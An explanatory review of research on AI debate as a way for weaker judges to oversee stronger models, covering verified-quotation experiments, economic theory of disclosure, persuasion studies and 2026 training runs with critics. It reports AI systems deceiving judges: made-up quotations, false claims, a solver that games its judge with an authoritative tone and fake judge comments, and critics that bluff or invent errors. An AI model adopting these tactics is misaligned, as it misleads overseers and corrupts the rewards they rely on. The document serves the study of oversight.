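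In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, with no consistent advantage for the truth. When a model had argued for a conspiracy theory, a later correction reversed the effect. An opposing argument can therefore undo false persuasion, but in this experiment the truthful side spoke last. In a debate, both sides get to answer, and the judge doesn't know which one is offering the correction.

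*AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) tested how accurately people with mainstream or sceptical views judged disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change. On the COVID-19 claims, people who heard two AI advisers on opposite sides judged 10% more accurately than those who heard a single adviser, who was right half the time. So an opponent can help even when people start with strong opinions. But the researchers could mark these claims as true or false, which they couldn't do with answers to a question like how high a minimum wage should be.

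## How much depends on evidence the judge can check?

An opponent can point out a lie, but the judge still has to work out which side is lying. In the hidden-text experiments, verified quotations help the judge do this because neither debater can fake one. The quotations seem to matter more than the arguments around them. When Khan and colleagues varied what debaters could write, the AI judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone.

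### What the quote checker checks

Debaters put each quotation between tags so the software can find it and label it verified or unverified. A quotation without tags gets no label, and the judge should treat it as unverified. Both debaters see the labels in the next round and are instructed to point out when an opponent has quoted nothing. A similar system in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* marked a quotation as unverified even if the debater had miscopied it by accident.

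A match shows only that the quoted words are in the story. The software does not check who says them, whether that character is telling the truth, or what comes before and after. A debater could quote "the captain had killed him" from the sentence "Nobody believed that the captain had killed him," and the software would mark the quote as verified.

The debater's interpretation of a quote also goes unchecked. In one of Khan and colleagues' examples, a debater argues that a story's narrator does not see a character called Gorb as a hero, and quotes the narrator's words "Good-by, Mr. Gorb" as proof of a complete lack of faith or admiration. The words appear in the story, but the judge has to decide whether they support that reading.

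Debaters can also leave things out. Khan and colleagues looked at every consultancy in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 74% of them, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending that answer. Judges often asked for contrary evidence, but if none appeared, they could not tell whether the story contained none or the consultant was hiding it.

In 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, one factor was that the correct answer was hard to support with any quotation. In 14%, it required a large inference or a guess beyond the text.

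### Quotations without arguments

Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by running debates and consultancies with quotations only, arguments only, or both. GPT-4-Turbo played every role, and the debaters and consultants used best-of-16 sampling.

In both protocols, the judge did worst with arguments only. The researchers attributed this to debaters and consultants being able to lie more easily when defending a wrong answer. The judge did much better with quotations only than with quotations and arguments together. Adding arguments therefore helped the wrong side more than the right side, perhaps because an argument can explain away a passage that contradicts it. The researchers still used both in their main experiments because the combination is easier to read and closer to how people use chatbots.

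Kenton and colleagues (2024) take this as a sign that checking quotations contributes more to the judge's accuracy than arguing does. They also doubt that a human supervising a far more capable AI would have such a reliable checker.

The test used a single level of debater skill and an AI judge. It shows that quotations made the judge more accurate, but not whether more persuasive debaters would still help the judge without them. Finding that out would require repeating the whole tournament without the checker.

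Indirect evidence suggests that quotations help make a debater strong. GPT-4-Turbo, usually the strongest debater in the tournament, had a notably low share of unverified quotations. Claude models quoted more often but in shorter pieces. Weaker debaters repeated themselves more and were more likely to make up quotations. Khan and colleagues counted a quotation as made up if it was longer than seven words and resembled nothing in the story. The debaters that Arnesen and colleagues trained also learned to quote more. Human judges seem to have relied on quotations too, since 81% of the 16 who answered a survey during the early rounds of testing said they based their decisions mostly on them.

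Khan and colleagues expect debates on other subjects to need their own kinds of verifiable evidence, such as simulations in mathematics or experimental data in physics. Without such evidence, a debater could invent a story to suit its answer.

### Cheap talk and verifiable evidence

Economists have long studied what a listener can learn from a speaker who has something to gain. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of their models into two kinds. In models of "cheap talk", the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener cannot check it. In models of verifiable disclosure, the speaker can withhold information but cannot lie.

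In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed cheap talk between a well-informed speaker and a listener who then makes a decision that affects both. In every equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side would gain by behaving differently, the speaker reports only a range in which the truth lies.

For example, suppose a seller knows a car's quality on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The seller wants the buyer's estimate to be as close as possible to 10 points above the truth. If the buyer believed exact figures, the seller would always add 10. The seller can credibly tell the buyer only whether the quality is below or above 30.

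The buyer then estimates 15 or 65, the middle of each range. If the true quality is 30, the seller would like an estimate of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. For a worse car, 15 is closer to what the seller wants, and for a better one, 65 is closer, so the seller has no reason to lie about the range. If the seller wanted an estimate at least 25 points too high, the buyer couldn't trust even the range and would learn nothing.

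Debaters are more biased than this seller, because each wants the same verdict whatever the truth is. If an uncheckable statement made the judge more likely to choose answer A, the debater defending A would make it whether or not A was right, so a sensible judge should ignore it. Adding an opponent who can also say anything doesn't help, because both debaters would say the same things whichever answer was true. In the extreme case where a speaker's gain is exactly the listener's loss, cheap talk is no more useful than babbling, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

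Real arguments are a little more informative than in the theory, because a judge can sometimes spot a contradiction or a bad inference, and current chatbots are not perfect liars. But the theory is still a reason to expect arguments alone to do poorly, as they did in Khan and colleagues' test.

Evidence that the listener can verify changes the situation. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between interested parties then brings out all the relevant information. They found that it depends on the listener and on how far the parties' interests conflict:

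- If the listener is sophisticated and knows what evidence could exist and what the speakers want, competition may be unnecessary. Such a listener can treat a speaker's silence as bad news.
- If the listener is naive or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough.
- If the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the listener's need for knowledge and scepticism.

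According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, a central condition for full disclosure is that at least one speaker wants the truth known, whatever it is. A debate in the hidden-text setup meets this condition because one side always defends the right answer. A consultancy meets it only half the time, when its single speaker is assigned the right answer.

### Three passages against one

A hypothetical example shows how much checkable evidence can matter. A story contains three passages that support the right answer and one that supports the wrong answer. Advocates can quote only real passages, and the judge simply counts the passages quoted for each answer.

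With one advocate, the judge accepts the advocate's answer only if it sees at least one supporting passage. An advocate that finds every passage that helps its side will show three for the right answer or one for the wrong answer, so the judge accepts either answer. Half the advocates defend the wrong answer, so the judge is right 50% of the time. With two such advocates, one on each side, the judge sees three passages for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, and is always right.

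Less skilled advocates might overlook some passages. Suppose each advocate finds each helpful passage with the same probability, and the judge guesses when two advocates are tied.

| Chance of finding each passage | Judge accuracy, one advocate | Judge accuracy, two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64% | 65% |
| 50% | 69% | 81% |
| 90% | 55% | 99% |
| 100% | 50% | 100% |

In the 50% row, a lone advocate for the right answer finds at least one of its three passages 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). A lone advocate for the wrong answer finds its only passage 50% of the time. The judge therefore correctly accepts the right answer 87.5% of the time and correctly rejects the wrong answer 50% of the time, for an average accuracy of about 69%.

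With two advocates, the judge is right 93.75% of the time if the wrong side has found nothing, and 68.75% of the time if it has found its passage. These cases are equally likely, so accuracy is about 81%.

As the advocates' skill rises from 50% to 100%, the judge becomes less accurate with one advocate and more accurate with two. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern in consultancy and debate. In the example, the pattern appears even though no advocate lies, replies to an opponent or learns the judge's weaknesses. Skilled advocates find more evidence for the side that has more of it, and the judge can see this difference only if both sides search.

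A better-informed judge would not need the second advocate. If it knew that right answers always have three supporting passages, it could insist on seeing three, and with a perfect advocate it would never be wrong. Such a judge is the informed listener in Milgrom and Roberts' analysis. Judges in the hidden-text setup cannot do this because they do not know what the story contains.

The two-advocate result also depends on the passages being real. If advocates could invent them, the wrong side could make up two more to force a tie and the right side could invent more in response, so the judge would learn nothing from the count.

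Verified evidence can also support the wrong answer. In a story whose narrator lies until the last page, three passages might support the wrong answer and only one the right answer. Two perfect advocates would then mislead the counting judge every time, and making advocates more skilled would make the judge less accurate. Khan and colleagues chose clear-cut questions, which made such cases unlikely in their experiments.

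### When evidence is costly to present

An opponent can sometimes make a speaker less forthcoming. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) studies speakers who each may have their own piece of evidence and can hide it but not falsify it. If presenting evidence costs nothing, each speaker reveals what it would have revealed alone, and the listener gains another source.

This changes when presenting evidence has a cost. Suppose the cost is equivalent to 7 points of the listener's confidence in the speaker's answer. Presenting a piece of evidence would leave the listener 60% confident, and silence would leave the listener at 50%, so a lone speaker gains 10 points by presenting it, which is worth the cost. If there is a second speaker, the first expects whatever the other reveals to move the listener towards 60% anyway, perhaps to 55% on average, because the first speaker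 believes its own evidence. Presenting the evidence then gains only 5 points, which is less than the cost, so the first speaker stays silent.

This can happen even when the two speakers want opposite verdicts, and the listener can end up worse off than if they had heard only one speaker. In the debates about stories, quoting took little effort and both sides had the same text, so the problem probably didn't arise. It could arise in a debate about a scientific question if each side had to run its own experiments or search a large literature.

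Kartik and colleagues found the opposite effect when hiding evidence is costly, for example because an auditor might discover it and impose a penalty. In that case, adding a speaker makes the others reveal more, and the listener always benefits.

### Debates with and without a hidden text

In a 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues tested whether the advantage of debate extended beyond stories with quotable evidence. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets and made about five million calls to AI models. Every question had one right and one wrong answer.

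| Type of question | Question sets | What the judge could see |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | Stories; Wikipedia articles; advanced science questions with an expert's explanation | The question, the answers and passages quoted by the models |
| No hidden text | Academic knowledge; common misconceptions; advanced science without the explanation; school mathematics; logic puzzles | Everything the debaters could see |
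| Images | College-level questions with pictures | Everything the debaters could see |

The debaters and consultants in the main experiments were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debates lasted three rounds, and each debater chose the best of four drafts. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge questions with images.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all three types of question. Kenton and colleagues caution that consultancy is an easy protocol to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A harder test is whether judges are more accurate with debate than when they answer alone, without access to any hidden text.

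| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, hidden text | Debate compared with answering alone, no hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On questions with images, the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). On questions without a hidden text, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters. The researchers conclude that debate helped little or not at all on these questions.

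All four judges, including Gemma 7B, were most accurate when they could see the full text and answer for themselves, and less accurate when they judged a debate with the text hidden.

The results probably differ between the types of question partly because a judge with the same information as the debaters has less to learn from them. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that training prepares chatbots better for answering questions than for judging debates, and suggest training judges for the task.

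These results do not show how much verification helps on its own. The hidden-text questions differed from the others in two ways: the judge lacked information, and the debaters could supply it in verified passages. The comparison of quotations with arguments separates these differences better, but Khan and colleagues ran it only on science fiction stories.

### Evidence the judge can see but fails to use

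Access to evidence helps only if the judge can use it. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Solving these puzzles means working out what follows from made-up facts and rules, so the judge had everything it needed to check the reasoning. In 11 of the 12, the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument, but the judge failed to act on the objection.

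They also read 12 misjudged debates about common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the debater defending the wrong answer had interpreted it to suit that answer. Only one was impossible to judge without verified outside information.

Asking judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict either made no significant difference to their accuracy or reduced it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that weaker judges may have followed their own reasoning and ignored the debaters' better reasoning.

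### Stronger debaters and different kinds of question

The type of question also affected whether more persuasive debaters helped. Kenton and colleagues compared five debaters, ranging from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro with best-of-four. The gain in judge accuracy was clearer on questions about a text hidden from the judge, where the correct side's advantage also grew slightly. On questions without a hidden text, debater ratings and judge accuracy varied less, and the correct side's advantage showed no clear trend.

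The correct side had an advantage with every debater, especially on questions without a hidden text. Letting the judge see the whole problem may increase that advantage, but better debaters will not necessarily increase it further. The researchers doubt that Khan and colleagues' result carries over reliably to other kinds of question.

### A model that chooses its own answer

Consultants and debaters usually defend an assigned answer, but a chatbot normally gives the answer it thinks is right. Kenton and colleagues approximated this by looking only at cases where a consultant's assigned answer matched the model's own, which they call open consultancy. In open debate, one debater defends the model's preferred answer and its opponent defends the other. The model preferred the right answer on 88% of hidden-text questions, 84% of questions without a hidden text and 71% of questions with images.

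In open consultancy, the judge was about as convinced when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. When an opponent argued against the model, the judge did slightly worse if the model's choice was right and much better if it was wrong.

On hidden-text questions, open consultancy still led to higher accuracy overall, because a judge that simply agrees with a usually correct model will usually be correct too. But such a judge never catches the model's mistakes, and using its verdicts as rewards reinforces them. Judges in open debate are somewhat less accurate when the model is right, but they catch more of its wrong answers.

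### Listening to a chatbot

Someone talking to a single chatbot is in a similar position to the judge in open consultancy, but usually without verified quotations. The chatbot may be right most of the time, but the listener has little evidence for telling when it is wrong. The political chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues studied were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, and a listener can hardly check many of those before the next reply.

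Chatbots changed people's opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, even though in theory listeners should discount claims that a chatbot would make whether or not they were true. A second chatbot arguing the other side could supply missing facts and challenge false ones. But if it could also invent statistics, a listener who knew little about the subject might be unable to tell which chatbot was right.

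The nearest equivalent of the quote checker would be software that matched a chatbot's quotations and figures to trusted sources and labelled those it found there. Labels alone would not stop a chatbot from choosing only the sources that suited its case, so an opponent would still be useful. People would also have to pay attention to the labels, which Khan and colleagues' AI judge did not do at first. Wen and colleagues' trained model misled people even when they could read the source passage.

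## Does the question need a fixed correct answer?

Two AI models can debate a question that has no correct answer, and a judge can still pick a winner, but researchers need a correct answer to measure the judge's accuracy. Khan and colleagues also used the answer key to choose their questions and pair the options, but they selected arguments only for how persuasive they were. After the questions and options were set, the debates and verdicts would have been the same without the key, which was needed only to calculate accuracy.

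A fixed answer may also make one side easier to argue, but this advantage comes from the evidence, and the answer key only records which side has the advantage. A question can have a definite answer but little evidence that a debater could show a judge, while a question with no agreed answer can have plenty of relevant facts.

### Questions that careful readers agree on

Khan and colleagues filtered the reading test more strictly than its creators had. They kept a question only if every untimed reader thought it was answerable and unambiguous, and the answer they voted for matched the question writer's. For the human experiments, they also removed questions that made no sense with two options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer. Nobody could judge two questions about the same story, which left 200 questions for those experiments.

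Agreement matters for scoring. Suppose the official answer is no better than a coin toss on a share d of the questions, and a judge is right with probability a on the rest. The judge's measured accuracy is then

(1 − d) × a + d/2.

A judge who is right 90% of the time on the clear questions would score only 82% if a fifth of the questions had arbitrary answers.

The filter probably affects the debates too. If everyone who reads the whole story agrees on the answer, the story probably settles the question. If most people who only skim it get the answer wrong, the evidence is probably hard to find. On questions like these, skill helps a debater on the correct side a lot. If careful readers were evenly split, better debaters might just make both answers sound more convincing. Khan and colleagues did not run their tournament on disputed questions, so their results cannot show whether the trend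 would hold for them.

For the wrong answer, however, the researchers used the option that readers found most tempting, partly because a story contains many quotations that seem to support it. On other tests, models often could not build a plausible case for a wrong answer, so they conceded, which made the judge's task easy.

### When the truth has little advantage

A fixed correct answer is not enough to ensure that more persuasive debaters make judges more accurate. The mathematics and logic questions in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study had fixed answers, but debate helped judges little or not at all. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found in four experiments that a model arguing alone can be only slightly more persuasive when it argues for the truth.

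Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend, and it could make false claims. The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record, and in the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. The AI adviser was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, which also used human advisers.

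The table shows how often participants switched to the adviser's answer. The last column gives the accuracy they would end up with if half the advisers were right. They would start at 50%, because the adviser always disagrees with them.

| Adviser and conversations | Switched when adviser was right | Switched when adviser was wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, experiment 1, questions people were unsure about | 76% | 82% | 47% |
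| AI, experiment 4, questions people were confident about | 78% | 63% | 58% |
| Human, experiment 4, questions people were confident about | 65% | 33% | 66% |
| AI, first and last conversations from all experiments | 81% | 71% | 55% |

Human advisers gained 32 points from being right and the AI gained 15, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.27). The AI was more persuasive than the human advisers both when it was right and when it was wrong, but its advantage was larger when it was wrong, so its listeners ended up less accurate.

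The researchers estimated that the advantage of truth grew with people's initial confidence, from about 1 point at 50% confidence to 17 points at 90%. Most of this difference arose because people who were already right were harder to mislead when they were more confident. Confidence was a poor sign of knowledge, though, because 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

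Judges in the reading experiments probably had little confidence to begin with, because Khan and colleagues chose old science fiction stories that the judges were unlikely to know. Even so, human judges were more accurate with a single consultant than on their own. The verified quotations probably helped, since the advisers in the newer study had nothing like them.

The AI made false statements in 94% of the conversations where it defended a wrong answer, compared with 7% of those where it defended a right one. People still often accepted the wrong answer.

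Part of the truth's advantage came from AI advisers conceding. They did so in 8% of conversations when defending a wrong answer, but in only one of 1,467 when defending a right one. Almost half of the concessions were on one puzzle, about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day. Without the conversations that ended in a concession, the 10-point advantage in the last row of the table was no longer quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, so newer models may help people less in this way.

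The right answer was usually the one the AI would have given if asked directly, so the AI may have argued better for right answers because they matched its own rather than because they were true.

### Debates about moral questions

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested how a model's own opinion affects its debating on questions with no answer key. They started with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas and some matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models answered each question several times, and the researchers treated a model's usual answer as its belief. They kept the 145 questions on which every model kept its own answer when they reworded the question. Some of these are hardly controversial, such as whether a judge should take a bribe to free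 a defendant.

All four models won more debates, and were more persuasive in consultancy, when they argued for the answer they already favoured. Carro and colleagues say this supports the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

Another possible explanation is the judge's own opinions. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same answer to a given question no matter who defended it about 78% of the time in consultancy and 85% in debate. Chatbots have similar training, so the judge may have shared many of the debaters' opinions. A model defending its own view would then win more often without arguing any better.

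Ratings of the arguments fit this explanation. GPT-5 compared arguments that each model had written for and against its own view, without knowing which was which. It tended to rate the arguments against the model's view as clearer, more relevant and better supported. Carro and colleagues suggest that defending a position one does not believe may require a more elaborate argument, as lying sometimes does in people. But if better arguments had decided the debates, the models should have won more often when arguing against their own views, and they did not.

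The order of speaking also seemed to matter. In one version, the debaters took turns, so the second speaker could answer the first in every round and had the last word. Each pair of models had 290 debates, and in five of the six pairings the second speaker won significantly more than half.

Some of these wins may instead have happened because the first speaker picked a less popular answer and left the better one to its opponent. The first speaker chose its side after reading a description of a judge who would disagree with its usual opinion, and models often switched sides to suit this judge. The real judge did not play this character and had instructions to be objective.

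The order in which debaters move can matter even when the question has a correct answer. In the digit game that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018, the honest program won 90.4% of games when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. When the dishonest program did not have to commit to a label, those figures were 81.5% and 67.4%. Irving and colleagues suggested having both sides move at once or holding two debates with the order reversed. Khan and colleagues had both sides move at once.

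### What would count as being better informed?

Irving and colleagues allowed debate on questions whose right answer differs from person to person. In one example, a traveller asks where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The best destination depends on the traveller's tastes, but Alice and Bob end up arguing about whether the passport can arrive in time, which is a question of fact.

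Political issues mix facts and values in the same way. Suppose a higher minimum wage would raise the pay of 100 workers but eliminate some other jobs. Ann thinks one lost job is as bad as 20 pay rises are good, so she should support the policy only if fewer than five jobs are lost. Ben thinks one lost job is as bad as 10 pay rises are good, so he should support it only if fewer than ten are lost. Both expect two lost jobs and support the policy. If they learn that the true figure is seven, Ann should change her mind and Ben shouldn't. Both are then better informed, even though they now disagree.

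So measuring how far opinions move, as Hackenburg and colleagues did, cannot show whether people have become better informed. Several other measures could help, but each has a weakness.

| Measure | Possible test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Ask about facts that bear on the issue, and give credit for well-judged confidence | The choice of facts can favour one side |
| Understanding of both sides | Ask people to explain the opposing case, and let its supporters rate the explanation | People can explain a case well and still believe false claims |
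| Fit with a person's values | Record people's priorities first, then check whether their opinion follows from those priorities and the facts | A good argument may change someone's priorities |
| Stability | Ask for an opinion after each statement | Stubborn people have stable opinions too |
| Resistance to bias | Change the order or wording of the debate and see whether the verdict changes | A judge can be consistent because it ignores the arguments |

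The last two build on suggestions by Irving and colleagues. They wrote that debate is not working if each new statement still swings the judge's view at the end, and they proposed testing whether longer debates reduce bias on questions that people tend to answer with bias when unaided. Consistency is a limited measure, because the verdicts of Carro and colleagues' judge hardly varied but may have reflected its own opinions.

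The reading test suggests a more demanding standard, because its official answers are roughly what people conclude after reading the whole text with no time limit. For a political issue, researchers could give people several days with the evidence and the best arguments from each side, and record their conclusions. They could test whether a short debate brings similar people closer to those conclusions. People with different values would still disagree, so the standard would have to vary by group.

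Judges might also need more than two options. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward a debater who admits that a question is too hard to settle and successfully defends that admission. In Ann and Ben's case, the honest answer might be that nobody knows how many jobs the policy would eliminate.

### Should debaters choose their own side?

Irving and colleagues let debaters choose their answers partly to avoid explicitly training them to deceive. In their experiment, though, they made one player honest and the other dishonest, because honesty must be the best strategy if an honest player can beat any liar.

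Letting debaters choose which answer to defend might favour the truth, because the right answer could give them a better chance of winning. Suppose a debater with the right answer beats one with the wrong answer 76% of the time, which is how often the AI judge was right in Khan and colleagues' main test. If both debaters defend the same answer, each wins half the time. Choosing the right answer then raises a debater's chance of winning from 24% to 50% if the opponent is right, and from 50% to 76% if the opponent is wrong.

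| Debater's choice | Wins if opponent defends the right answer | Wins if opponent defends the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 50% | 76% |
| Wrong answer | 24% | 50% |

Choosing the right answer adds 26 points to a debater's chance of winning, whatever the opponent does. A debater that knows the right answer but cannot predict the judge should therefore always choose that answer.

But 76% is an average, and on some questions the judge leans towards the wrong answer. A debater that can tell when this happens will do better by defending that answer. Its opponent has the same reason to switch, so both may defend the wrong answer on the questions where the judge most needs to hear the case for the right one.

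The models in Carro and colleagues' experiment behaved in much this way. They often gave up their own view when a description of the judge suggested it would be unpopular, but rarely did so without a description. Expecting an opponent did not reliably stop them. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they would be arguing alone, but the two OpenAI models switched more often before a debate.

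Assigning sides guarantees that someone defends the right answer. But it also means that a model spends half its training arguing for wrong answers, and in Arnesen and colleagues' experiment the model seems to have improved at this almost as much as at arguing for right ones.

A debater with a wrong answer is also not necessarily lying. Carro and colleagues point out that lying means asserting something one believes is false, and a debater may sincerely believe a wrong answer and argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* gives some evidence that sincerity matters. Its human advisers persuaded 43% of people when they defended a wrong answer they had chosen themselves before the conversations, but only 26% when they had originally chosen the right answer and had to argue against it.

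## Does the benefit survive stronger training?

In two 2026 experiments, training a model against a critic improved its answers to mathematics problems. The reward was based on the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. In both experiments, the critic also learned to win with bad arguments. Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words, and their judge stayed reliable for much longer than without a critic. Wells and colleagues allowed longer critiques, and their judge came to reject many correct solutions.

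Both teams used reinforcement learning, which puts more pressure on a judge than best-of-N selection or the two rounds of preference training that Arnesen and colleagues gave their debater.

### A critic kept the judge reliable

Kenton and colleagues trained a solver, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept fixed throughout. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems held back for testing. The solver started slightly below that level and soon surpassed it. The researchers chose this setup because they expect AI companies to use each generation of models to grade the next.

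One model played both solver and critic, with different instructions for each role, and could reason privately before writing. The solver wrote a solution, the critic wrote a critique of it, and in one version the solver then wrote a rebuttal. The judge saw the problem and everything both had written, and decided whether the solver's final answer was correct. This training did not use the correct answers. The researchers used them only to measure the results and to train a comparison model directly on them.

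| Reward | Critic | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's approval | No | 72.6% | Fell |
| Judge's approval | Yes | 74.7% | Held roughly steady |
| Correct answers | No | 77.3% | Levelled off |

Training on correct answers beat training on approval alone by 4.7 points, and adding a critic gained 2.1 of them. That is the "45% performance gap recovered" in the paper's abstract:

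(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 0.45.

The gain is small in absolute terms, and the 45% is rough because the model trained on correct answers had only one run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that the critic raised the peak. They acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

The change in accuracy after the peak matters more, because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and would probably keep training while the reward is still rising. With a critic, training past the peak lowered accuracy only slightly.

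The judge's own performance explains much of the difference. Kenton and colleagues measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of correct solutions the judge approves, and FN is the number of correct solutions it rejects. FP is the number of wrong solutions it approves, and TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores about 0.

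Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 60 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The judge's MCC is 0.52. The solver then learns to sound more convincing, and the judge approves 68 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones. The solver's average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.93, although it still gets only 70 solutions right, and the judge's MCC falls to 0.25. The real training run without a critic followed this pattern, except that the solver's answers eventually got worse too.

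In that run, the solver learned to rely on shortcuts and an authoritative tone, and to add fake comments from the judge or an opponent. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic present, the solver still took shortcuts but did not adopt the authoritative tone or add fake comments.

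### Tricks spread more easily than mathematics

Kenton and colleagues compared how well each kind of training carried over to new problems. The model trained on correct answers earned a much higher reward on its training problems than on new ones. The difference was much smaller for the models trained on the judge's approval. This contrast grew when the researchers cut the training set to a fifth of its size.

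They conclude that learning to convince a judge can generalise more easily than learning to solve problems. A convincing tone works on almost any problem, while a method for one kind of geometry problem may be useless on the next. A model could therefore pick up a habit from a few problems where the judge is easy to fool and carry it over to all the others.

This may be why fixed critics, which helped in Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiment, did not help in the team's preliminary reinforcement learning runs. Kenton and colleagues give no figures for those runs.

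### Rebuttals helped a weaker judge

The standard judge could work through many of the problems itself. To see what would happen if it could not, Kenton and colleagues stopped it from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words.

Without a critic, the solver now fooled the judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and adding a rebuttal after the critic helped more. With both, the solver was nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and only a critic.

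The debates were poor. The critic often bluffed, for example by making up quotations from the solution, and the solver replied with accusations and emphatic formatting. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read. A false criticism probably does less damage when the solver can deny it and point to the relevant line.

When Elasky and colleagues ran debates with untrained debaters, by contrast, later speeches hardly changed the verdicts. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an online account of that work, cautions that rebuttals could still have value during training. An untrained critic has not yet learned to bluff, so a rebuttal has less to correct.

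### Rewards outweighed instructions

The standard instructions told the critic to put the truth before winning and to confirm correct solutions. In other runs, it was told to present the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, critics behaved the same way under both sets of instructions. Early in training they often conceded that a solution was correct, but later they rarely did. They looked for skipped steps and unjustified claims, which are fair to criticize, but also for trivial ambiguities in the wording of the problem.

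The same thing happened to a solver that the researchers had told to give wrong answers and hide the mistake. Its accuracy started much lower but peaked at a level similar to the ordinary solver's. It learned to ignore the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

A critic instructed to mislead was harder to correct. With the weakened judge, it kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing it. The solver's answers still improved about as much as they did against an ordinary critic. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a model instructed to mislead may be easier to correct than one that has learned to mislead.

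### Knowing the truth did not make a critic convincing

The critic's reward stopped rising fairly early in training. To find out whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability, the researchers held the solver's solutions fixed and trained the critic alone, this time using the correct answers.

In one version, the critic was rewarded for correctly saying whether each solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well on new problems. In the other, it was rewarded when the judge reached the correct verdict. It had to defend right solutions and attack wrong ones, so misleading the judge brought no reward, but progress was slow. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too erratic to learn from, or that the judge may have tended to stick with its initial verdict.

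This casts some doubt on the idea that truth has a natural advantage in an argument. The critic could learn to recognise a wrong solution, but it struggled to learn how to convince the judge that the solution was wrong. Kenton and colleagues think it is harder to convince a judge of the truth than to exploit the judge's blind spots.

The judge's task may have made this worse. Its verdict depended only on the final answer, and a solver can make a mistake and still get the right number, so finding a flaw in the reasoning did not settle the verdict. To be certain, the judge had to work out the answer itself, which is much harder than checking one disputed step.

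### Better answers with a less reliable judge

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time. Their solver and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The judge was the weaker Llama 3.1 8B or, in some runs, the same model as the debaters. They used the harder problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition questions.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
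|---|---|---|
| Model's ability at the start | Well below its potential on these problems | Already able to solve most of the problems |
| Limit on each critique | 50, 100 or 150 words | 768 tokens |
| Last word | Critic, or solver in the version with a rebuttal | Critic |
| Solver's answers | Improved, then held steady | Kept improving |
| Judge | Stayed reliable for much longer than without a critic | Rejected more and more correct solutions |

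With the weak judge, the accuracy of the solver trained with a critic ended up between that of a solver trained without one and that of a solver trained on correct answers. With the stronger judge, the three kinds of training were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge could recognise nearly all correct solutions from the start.

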